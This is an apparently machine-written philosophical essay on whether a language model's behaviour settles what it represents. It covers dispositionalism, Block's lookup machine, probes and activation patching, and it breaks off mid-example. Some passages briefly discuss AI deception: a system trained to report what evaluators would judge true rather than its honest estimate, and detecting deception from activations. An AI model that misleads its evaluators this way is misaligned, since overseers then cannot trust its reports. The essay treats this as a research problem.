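# Whether behaviour alone settles what a language model represents, and what internal signals can show

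## What would it mean for behaviour to settle what a model represents?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When someone asks it whether 91 is prime, people ordinarily take its answer as a guide to what it knows or thinks. Researchers can also record the numbers the network computes while producing that answer. Sometimes those numbers indicate a different answer from the one the model gives, and then it is unclear which of the two, if either, shows what the model takes to be true. The underlying question is whether everything a system does, or would do, settles what it represents. Philosophers asked this about people and animals long before language models existed.

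An internal state has representational content when it is about something, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, even if they never arise. A glass is fragile, for example, even if it never falls. Behavioural evidence is what an observer can gather from a system's outputs, which show only a small fraction of its dispositions.

### Two questions in one

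"Behaviour settles content" may be a claim about what content is. On that reading, to believe that Paris is in France is just to have the right dispositions (to say so when asked, to plan a journey accordingly), and two systems with all the same dispositions have the same beliefs whatever goes on inside them. Whether this is true is the constitutive question, which belongs to metaphysics. The phrase may instead be a claim about method, that observed behaviour gives enough evidence to find out what the content is. Whether that is true is the evidential question.

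According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), acting as though something were true is good evidence of believing it, but philosophers dispute whether being disposed to act that way is "tantamount to" believing it or only an outward sign. Dispositionalists take the first view, interpretationists take a similar one, and representationalists take the second. The encyclopedia's *Behaviorism* distinguishes an attitude that demands behavioural evidence for any psychological hypothesis from analytical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk of mental states is talk of behavioural tendencies. The step from "behaviour warrants attributing a belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" needs its own argument, although *Behaviorism* describes it as short and in some ways appealing.

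Even if a model's behavioural dispositions settle what it represents, a finite test may not provide enough evidence, because it samples only some of those dispositions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback. For example, developers might train a system to answer questions about the weather, including questions about sunshine, which their instruments do not measure. Training could produce an honest system that reports its own best estimate, or one that reports whatever the human evaluators would judge to be true. The two receive identical rewards as long as the evaluators judge correctly, and their answers differ only later, in cases where the evaluators would be wrong. A dispositionalist can accept this result,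 because the two systems still differ in what they would do. The theorem does not establish how often training produces the honest system in practice.

Even if behaviour does not constitute what a model represents, it may be excellent evidence of it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer does not constitute the temperature of the room, but people can read the temperature from it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat the two issues separately for credences, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition. They think it at least plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They argue separately that, even if these credences exist, the usual tests may fail to track them.

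### Representing, believing and asserting

Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One person may believe a proposition that others only hope, doubt or fear is true, though all of them represent it.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that belief is special because of its standard of correctness. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, while someone who only imagines it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state does its job if it improves the predictions, whether or not it is true, so they conclude that even a state that represents the world would not be a belief. They think further training that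 rewards truthfulness could change that. The argument assumes that whether a state is a belief depends on what the state is supposed to do, which a dispositionalist could reject. But it shows that "the model represents P" and "the model believes P" need separate support.

Stories give an everyday example of this gap. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which two painters use different colours and a character sees only one of them at work. The model has to say what colour the character would think the painted object is. Three models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) did this whichever painter acted last, but three with about 3 billion did not do so reliably. To succeed, a model has to keep track of what colour someone else believes the object to be, which does not commit the model to sharing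 that belief.

Asserting something is also different from believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A liar asserts something without believing it. An observer can often check a person's words against their actions, but nearly everything a chat model does is produce more words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily modifies whatever beliefs a model has, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A sentence that a model produces may therefore express a belief, a role, or neither.

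### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes tools for looking inside models, reports that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions, and a second component transforms the list at each position.

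Each layer in turn adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The last position matters most for the answer because each position in such a model can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt.

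After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program then picks a token, either the one with the highest probability or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

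Suppose two models share a vocabulary of two tokens, YES and NO. Model A gives them logits of 2 and 1, and model B gives them logits of 5 and 1.

| | Logit of YES | Logit of NO | Logit margin | Probability of YES | Printed answer (highest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | YES |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | YES |

The logit margin is the difference between the two scores. With only two tokens, it determines their probabilities, so logits of 12 and 8 would also give 0.98. Both models print YES, but they differ in disposition, which the printed answers alone don't show. If a change to the prompt lowered the logit of YES by 2 in both models, A would print NO and B would still print YES. If the program instead drew tokens at random according to their original probabilities, A would print NO about 27 times in 100 and B about twice.

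That may not be a difference in confidence about the question. As Keeling and Street point out, the probabilities attach to tokens, not to propositions as credences do. The probabilities also depend on the temperature, a number set by the user that divides every logit in the softmax formula. Model A answers YES with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, and so does model B at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice.

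### Four grades of behavioural evidence

The thesis depends heavily on what counts as "behaviour". The narrowest evidence is one answer to one prompt. A model's statement that it is 75 per cent sure is also evidence of this kind, despite the number, because it is one sampled output among several the model might have given.

The second grade is the set of probabilities over possible answers, which an observer can read off directly or estimate by asking many times. Hofweber and colleagues use these to measure credence as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of either assenting or dissenting. If a model puts 0.6 on yes, 0.2 on no and the rest on evasions, its credence is 0.75. Keeling and Street object that measures of this type discard some answers, such as "probably" and "unsure", that also express an attitude to the question. Hofweber and colleagues seem justified in leaving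 hedges out, since they do so in order to be able to check whether a model's hedging matches its credence. It is harder to answer the objection that two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities, and that there is no reason to treat one wording as the right one. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that lies.

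Because a model's answers can differ between wordings, there is reason to move to the third grade, answers across many prompts and situations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the hidden werewolf in a party game, and which way a social-science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that a single degree of belief, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's replies about a case, and that the chance of each decision rose steadily with it. They inferred this number from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked those other replies correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent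 for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

This is far better evidence than any single answer. But it covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The results bear on the evidential question but don't help settle the constitutive one.

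The fourth grade adds what a model does after further training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models after training meant to instil opposite beliefs. Models trained towards the negative belief about competence answered "I don't know" more often than those trained towards the positive one, by 7 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. If training on one kind of response also changes responses it did not target, the pattern of those changes is some evidence of how the model organises what it has learned. A shared belief would explain the changes, but so might a looser association between gloomy kinds of text.

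This grade can separate systems that the third cannot. For example, two tiny networks could each multiply their input by 4, one by multiplying by 1 and then by 4, the other by 2 and then by 2. They give the same output for every input. Training adjusts each factor in proportion to its effect on the output, so the same small training step that lowers the output (a step of 0.01 on an input of 1) leaves the first network multiplying by 3.83 and the second by 3.92. Nobody would say that the two networks had represented different things, but they did have different dispositions to learn, which no number of questions and answers before that step would have revealed.

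The thesis therefore depends on which grade of behaviour is meant. If behaviour means the printed answer, models A and B already refute the claim that it settles everything about a system's dispositions, let alone its content. If it means the answers to all possible prompts, a counterexample needs two systems that always give the same replies. If it includes the effects of training, even the two multipliers no longer count as behaving alike. Each wider grade makes the constitutive claim harder to refute but also weaker, because more of the internal structure makes some difference to "behaviour". For the evidential question, a wider grade means there is more to test, though the tester still sees only a sample of it.

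### Reading activations and changing them

Instead of gathering more outputs, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, without changing the model itself. For example, they might collect activations while a model processes a thousand statements, label each statement true or false, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes the common linear version, in which the formula multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

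The usual measure of a probe's success is AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe that scored every statement above 0.8 could still reach 1, and someone would still have to choose the cutoff above which a statement counts as true.

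High AUCs are not rare. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.92 and 0.99 for truth probes on two models, using statements that were not in the probes' training data. It also warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Keeling and Street argue that a probe would also succeed if the model had something like desires about the propositions, as long as the strength of those desires correlated with truth. A high AUC shows that the activations carry information about truth, which is not enough to show that the model has beliefs.

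An intervention goes further by changing an activation to see whether the output changes as expected. In activation patching, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as a common method, researchers run the model on two prompts, say one about Paris and one about Rome. They then rerun the Rome prompt with one activation copied in from the Paris run. If the answer switches from Italy to France, that activation affected the answer. A probe can find information that plays no part in anything the model does, so *PatchLens* claims too much when it says that observation shows what a model represents. Its claim that intervention shows what the model uses is more defensible, but the researcher still learns the patch's effect from the model's output.

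## Why think that dispositions are all there is to belief?

If researchers knew what a language model would do in every possible situation, reading its activations could tell them nothing more about how it would act. Dispositionalists think it could also tell them nothing more about what the model believes. Philosophers developed this position for humans, and most of the arguments for it still use human examples.

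### Ryle and the interpretationists

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an influential early version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and will object when others deny it. They are also prone, in Ryle's words, "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". For Ryle, having the belief is having this whole set of tendencies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) that the passage also covers feelings and imaginings, which nobody else can observe, even though readers usually class Ryle as a behaviourist.

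A purely behavioural account of belief runs into a circularity problem. If Geronimo believes that his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes, he will set off for the station only if he wants to meet her. Defining the belief therefore requires mentioning a desire, which in turn has to be defined by mentioning beliefs. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes the standard solution, the Ramsey sentence, which David Lewis applied to psychology in 1972. It replaces every mental word in the account with a variable. For Geronimo, the sentence might begin: "There are two states, x and y, such that reading a timetable tends to produce x, a long separation tends to produce y, and anyone in both tends to go to the station." This defines both states together without using the words "belief" or "desire". Functionalists, who define mental states by their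 causes and effects, rely on this method. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too, as long as they let the variables stand for whatever inner conditions underlie the dispositions. They would then have to accept that inner states exist, but not any particular account of them.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett start instead from how one person makes sense of another's behaviour. Davidson's interpreter works out what a speaker means and believes at the same time, assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right. Dennett's observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and if such predictions are reliable, the system is a believer. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, counts both as allies because on their views the brain matters only through its effects on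 behaviour. He points out that, on this kind of view, a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who believes this, though no such thing is physically possible.

Lewis fits less well in this group. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but a different physical basis. He also imagined a madman who is in the same inner state as other people in pain, but whose state has quite different causes and effects. Lewis held that both are in pain. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) thinks that Lewis probably held the same view of belief, in which case he and Lewis "agree about Martians but disagree about madmen". If so, a person's own dispositions would not settle what that person believes, because the inner state's usual role in other people would also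 count.

### What belongs to the surface

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism. It holds that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on superficial facts about it, and that these facts make up the belief rather than merely accompany it. What counts as superficial varies with the subject. One superficialist about cats might accept a robot as a cat if it looks and behaves like one. Another might count internal organs as superficial, and so require a heart and kidneys but no particular DNA or evolutionary history.

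For belief, the surface consists of three kinds of disposition. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so when asked and to go to the fridge when they want a beer. They also have phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise if they find the fridge empty. Finally, they have cognitive dispositions, which are dispositions to move into other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Neurons and the low-level organisation of the mind lie beneath the surface.

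Schwitzgebel calls the dispositions that people would associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. On his account, to have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere agreement with a sentence that states the belief is not enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Joe, who is stingy, believes there is beer in his fridge but may tell a thirsty guest that he has none. The lie does not count against his belief, because he will act as if he has beer again once the guest has gone. If he denied having beer without such a reason, people would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate the excused cases from the others. He compares the claim that Los Angeles traffic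 slows at five o'clock, which nobody gives up because of a public holiday. This approach seems reasonable for people, whose motives are often familiar, but it is harder to apply to a chat model that denies something while playing a character, because observers disagree about what conditions are normal for the model.

Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs have the same structure as personality traits. To be an extravert is to enjoy parties, talk readily, take the lead in company and so on. An extravert's brain explains these tendencies, but an entity with the same tendencies and a completely different brain would be just as extraverted. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he compares requiring a stored representation behind every belief to requiring every extravert to have an internal switch set to "E". Even if scientists found such a switch, extraversion would still be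 the pattern of tendencies.

The comparison works best for broad beliefs, such as the belief that one's children's happiness matters more than their grades. It is less natural for the belief that Sacramento is the capital of California. In the discussion beneath his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel contrasts trait-like beliefs with a stored piece of information about Sacramento, and says he designed his account for the vague, trait-like kind. Tests of language models mostly concern specific facts like the one about Sacramento.

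### Why stop at the surface?

Schwitzgebel's intuitive defence begins with an alien whose internal architecture is as different from a human's as possible. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on the human internet. It recoils and utters a sentence in its own language, using a word it regularly applies to things it finds repellent. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its experiences and inferences fit the same pattern. He expects most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without first asking how its mind works.

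Schwitzgebel also considers the reverse case, in which a 22nd-century brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" wherever Andi's mind is supposed to keep its beliefs. Yet Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her they were six. He concludes that she does not believe what the scanner found.

The alien case shows that belief does not require a human architecture, but many representationalists could accept this if the alien had representations in some other form. Andi is a harder case for them, but they can reply that a sentence that never guides her speech or reasoning does not play the causal role of a belief, so their view does not count it as one either. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply. For each rival theory, he proposes to find the widest gap it allows between inner structure and dispositions,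 and then to ask whether people would do better to go by the structure or the dispositions. He bets that the dispositions will usually be the better choice. This is a prediction, and a representationalist may fairly ask to see the comparisons made.

The pragmatic defence is based on why people care about beliefs. Someone may wonder what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because they are choosing her a birthday present, or because they worry that she is silently judging a new boyfriend who wears them. Schwitzgebel imagines that English kept the word "belief" for people with the usual inner architecture and used "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but a different architecture. If Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, speakers would want a third word for what the two have in common. They would use that word most of the time, especially for new acquaintances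 whose inner architecture they did not know. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already means what the third word would mean, or should mean it.

This rests on a general method that Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls pragmatic metaphysics. When the facts allow more than one reasonable way of classifying things, people may choose the classification that best serves their interests and values. A reader of the blog post objected that cognitive scientists care about something else when they study belief. Schwitzgebel replied that he wished they would call it by another name. He also conceded that if the representationalists turned out to be exactly right about the mind's architecture, his argument about the word "belief" would be weaker, though perhaps not destroyed.

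The pragmatic defence gives a good reason to use "belief" for a pattern of dispositions, but no reason to ignore the internal states underlying that pattern, which may be the best available guide to dispositions that nobody has yet observed in behaviour. A researcher who reads a model's activations to find out whether it would deceive people in an untested situation is asking about its dispositions, so Schwitzgebel could welcome the attempt.

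Schwitzgebel also argues that representationalism, the main alternative, claims too much about how minds are built. He lists three problems with it in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). First, when someone walks to the fridge, it is unclear whether the cause was a representation that there is beer in it or one that there is Lucky Lager in it. The second problem concerns tacit belief. A person who believes that there are eight planets would also agree that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127, and it is unclear which of these beliefs are stored and which the person would work out when asked. Third, beliefs can form and fade gradually, whereas a representation seems to be either stored or not. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that stored representations explain psychological findings that dispositions cannot.

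### In-between belief

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, takes the third problem to be Schwitzgebel's primary argument. The argument rests on cases like Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw the generalisation if she thought of such a word, but she usually doesn't.

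Schwitzgebel says that Ellen is between believing the generalisation and not believing it, because she has some of the dispositions in the stereotype and lacks others. In a debate about grammar it would be fair to say that she believes it, but anyone worried about her making mistakes in conversation should say that she doesn't. He thinks that once an observer has described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what she believes.

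Ellen is confident in some situations that the generalisation is true, and in others she would be confident that it is false. This differs from being unsure, since a person with a credence of 0.6 in the generalisation would hesitate over it in most situations. Geraldine's confidence also depends on the situation, as she sincerely tells a friend that her teenage son does not smoke marijuana but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. No single credence describes either woman's state of mind. Where Smolin and Wilder's single degree of belief predicts a model's replies badly, Schwitzgebel would describe which prompts bring out which answer and add nothing further about what the model believes.

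A representationalist is more likely to say that Geraldine has stored two contradictory representations and retrieves one or the other depending on the situation. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel replies that making sense of this claim requires saying in which respects she acts on each representation, and that doing so already gives the dispositional description. He is right that these details provide most of the explanation. But the two accounts lead to different research. If there are two stored representations, an experimenter might hope to find them separately and remove one without the other. The dispositional description alone implies nothing about whether that is possible.

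### Belief* for language models

Because Schwitzgebel's account includes conscious experience, it does not give a quick verdict on machines. An entity with no experiences at all could be at most an in-between believer, and he expects disputes about machine consciousness to go on for a long time. People will meanwhile need some way to talk about what these systems will say and do. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a second notion, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. He suggests that a language model believes* a proposition P if it meets roughly these conditions:

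1. It consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It often does so when P is relevant to something else that it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P or anything that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*, and it rarely produces text that would amount, from a human writer, to a claim not to know.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further claim Q that matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
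5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

He accepts that the conditions are imprecise, as they are for personality traits, and says that an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. In March 2025 he found that leading models often failed to meet them. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, gave the atomic number of cobalt, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. On common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, he judged models stable enough to count as having beliefs. These failures come from models that their makers have since replaced. Smolin and Wilder's later results suggest that more capable models are also more consistent, though they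 tested judgements under uncertainty rather than these five conditions.

Only the fourth condition mentions an internal state, and it identifies that state by what the state makes the model more likely to write. Detecting such a state with a probe would be evidence of a belief*, but a state that carried information about P and could never affect any output would be irrelevant to what the model believes*, even if a probe detected it.

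The same way of talking will be even harder to avoid with robots. Schwitzgebel describes a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a certain drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. The natural explanation is that it believed the pills were still there. He predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk and come to see the question of whether such a robot "really" believes anything as a philosopher's quibble.

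### From belief to content

None of this yet shows that behaviour settles what goes on inside. The word "content" can apply to a person's belief or to a state inside the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the word for the proposition that a person believes. A dispositionalist can say that this kind of content depends on which proposition's stereotype the person matches. That accounts for the content of the whole person's belief, but it leaves open whether some state inside the person, or some pattern of activations inside a model, has a content of its own.

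Schwitzgebel regards it as well established that the visual system represents motion, and he allows that a representation of P may be present whenever someone believes P. But he claims in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that "representation is not belief". An argument about belief therefore does not automatically settle what inner states represent.

For example, suppose two systems both store the names of all the planets. The first also stores the sentence "there are eight planets", while the second counts the names each time someone asks. Apart from response time, the two answer every question the same way. On a dispositional account, they have the same beliefs about the number of planets, at least if their experiences and inferences also match. But only the first has a stored state whose content is that there are eight.

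To rule out such differences, a dispositionalist would need the further premise that an inner state's content consists only in the dispositions of the system that has it. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* comes close to stating this premise. In it, Schwitzgebel gives representationalists two options. They may say that a system counts as storing the representation "there's beer in the fridge" whenever it has the dispositions of someone who believes it, in which case they are dispositionalists using misleading language. Or they may make specific claims about the system's architecture, which further research could show to be false. The first option amounts to the missing premise, but Schwitzgebel describes it as a concession his opponents could make and does not defend it himself. An interpretationist might accept the premise on the ground that nothing has content unless somebody could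 interpret it. As Schwitzgebel presents them, though, Davidson and Dennett make a claim about when a whole entity believes something, and the premise would extend that claim to the entity's parts.

Even what a person believes may depend on more than the person's movements. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. Wayne on Earth and his exact double Dwayne on Twin Earth make the same sounds and movements, but only Wayne seems to have beliefs about water. Schwitzgebel can allow for this by describing dispositions in terms of their surroundings. Only Wayne is disposed to treat a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child. Dispositions can distinguish the two men this way, but only because their descriptions include facts about the world outside each man.

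Including experience weakens the link to behaviour further. Suppose that two beings always act alike, and both grimace at plaid dungarees, but one feels revulsion and the other feels delight. On a behaviourist account both believe that the dungarees are hideous, but on Schwitzgebel's the second probably does not, because it lacks an important part of the stereotype. His full account therefore implies that even outward behaviour in every possible circumstance can fail to settle what someone believes. He has no strong objection to a purely behavioural alternative, though, and belief* is close to one. Behavioural dispositions settle what a model believes*, but only because he defined the term that way.

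## Why think that behaviour leaves content open?

The argument that behaviour leaves content open requires two systems that would behave alike in every situation but differ in what they represent. Philosophers and computer scientists have described such pairs. Some could never exist, but others run on an ordinary laptop.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks a behaviourist definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. According to the definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it is able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block regards this as an improvement on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. That test depends on how gullible the judge is, and the definition does not. His argument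 against it runs as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. The team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.
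4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition.
5. The machine is not intelligent.
6. Therefore, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Most of the controversy concerns the fifth step. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but an observer can learn nothing about his own ability from them. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, because its processing is so elementary. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information very differently from humans. But he admits that he cannot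 say what intelligent processing requires, beyond more "richness" than lookup provides.

Block's argument is about intelligence, but a similar one applies to content. Suppose a judge asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and later asks where to go to see it. Aunt Bertha presumably uses one piece of information to answer both questions. The machine's two answers come from separate entries, and a programmer could change one without affecting the other. The machine seems to have no single state about where the tower is, although it gives all the answers that a person with such a state would give.

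### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block considers the objection that the list would be impossibly long. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a machine could physically sustain. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times with every second of talk.

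Shieber then assumes that a machine can store one bit in each Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10^-35 metres long, which he calls a gross overestimate. Even then, a machine the size of the universe would run out of stored conversations after about 37 seconds, and signals would take billions of years to cross it. A machine small enough for signals to cross it during the test would run out after about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density and a radius of one mile, the limit falls below 6 seconds.

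Block replies that the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a merely logically possible machine is enough to refute it. This seems correct on the constitutive question. For the evidential question, however, it matters which systems could actually be producing the behaviour. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against a behavioural test, but his calculation largely removes that worry for tests longer than half a minute. A language model that converses sensibly for an hour cannot be looking up whole conversations. It may still have memorised many shorter passages, and Block himself suggests a hybrid machine that combines a smaller list with a set of conversational tricks.

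The fifth step is open to a different objection. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving conscious experience aside. The program loops through reading a message, updating its stored knowledge and replying. Compilers, which translate and rewrite programs, often "unroll" a loop by replacing repeated passes through the same instructions with separate copies of them. Because the conversation lasts only an hour and each message has a maximum length, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole loop, work out every reply in advance and leave only a table. No step would change the program's behaviour, and no person would have to write the replies. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would lose its mental states, so he concludes that anyone who credits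 the original program with such states should credit the table with them too.

This makes it harder to dismiss the table as obviously mindless. But a gradual process can still end with something unlike what it started with, just as removing grains one at a time can reduce a heap to a single grain. One stored fact about Aunt Bertha's husband might contribute to thousands of replies in the original program, whereas the table stores each of those replies as a separate entry and no single part holds the fact. McDermott could still say that the table as a whole remembers the husband, since each point in the conversation corresponds to a state of the original program. But that is a claim about what the whole system believes, and the contents of its parts do seem to have changed even though its behaviour has not.

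### Two records of a shop's opening hours

A much smaller example does not rely on intuitions about impossible machines. One program stores two bits, one for whether a shop opens on Saturday and one for whether it opens on Sunday. A second program stores a single bit for whether the shop opens on at least one of those days. If the shop opens only on Saturday, both programs correctly report that it opens at the weekend.

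Later tests can distinguish the two programs. Only the two-bit program can answer a question about Saturday alone. If someone tells both programs that the shop no longer opens on Saturdays, the two-bit program changes its first bit to 0 and now reports that the shop is closed all weekend. The one-bit program has no record of whether the shop opens on Sunday, so it must either keep its old answer for every shop that used to open at the weekend or withdraw it for all of them, including those that still open on Sunday.

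These tests use ordinary questions and messages, so the differences they reveal are differences in disposition. A dispositionalist can say that the programs never had the same beliefs, because only one of them believed that the shop opened on Saturday. The example shows that agreement can be misleading evidence of shared beliefs, since two systems may agree about "*p* or *q*" and respond quite differently to the next piece of news. It does not yet count against the claim that dispositions settle content.

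A threat requires two programs that respond alike to every question and every message. Suppose that a third program stores one bit for Saturday and another for whether Saturday and Sunday are the same, either both open or both closed. It works out Sunday from the two bits. With suitable rules for updating them, it always gives the same answers as the program that stores the days separately, and its programmer can make it take the same time. The two programs come apart only if someone reaches inside and flips a bit:

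| Program | First bit | Second bit | Open on Saturday? | Open on Sunday? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores each day | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Stores Saturday and "same" | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Stores each day, first bit flipped | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Stores Saturday and "same", first bit flipped | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

The claim that dispositions settle content excludes very little if dispositions include responses to every possible rearrangement of a system's insides. This is a problem for anyone who replies that the programs still differ in disposition because each would respond to the flip in its own way. Schwitzgebel's superficialism puts low-level organisation beneath the surface, so on his view their responses to the flip should not count.

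In that case the two programs have the same dispositions, but only one has a part that records whether the shop opens on Sunday. If the programs' parts have contents at all, those contents seem to differ. An interpretationist may reply that the programs differ only in how they store information, and that both take the shop to be closed on Sunday, which is reasonable to say of each program as a whole.

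### Networks that reach the same answer in different ways

Training can produce similar differences in real networks. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do modular addition and found that the networks used at least two methods, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle.

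On a 12-hour circle, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The "Clock" method multiplies and combines the coordinates of the two points so that their angles add. The result is 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The "Pizza" method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. Here the midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420.

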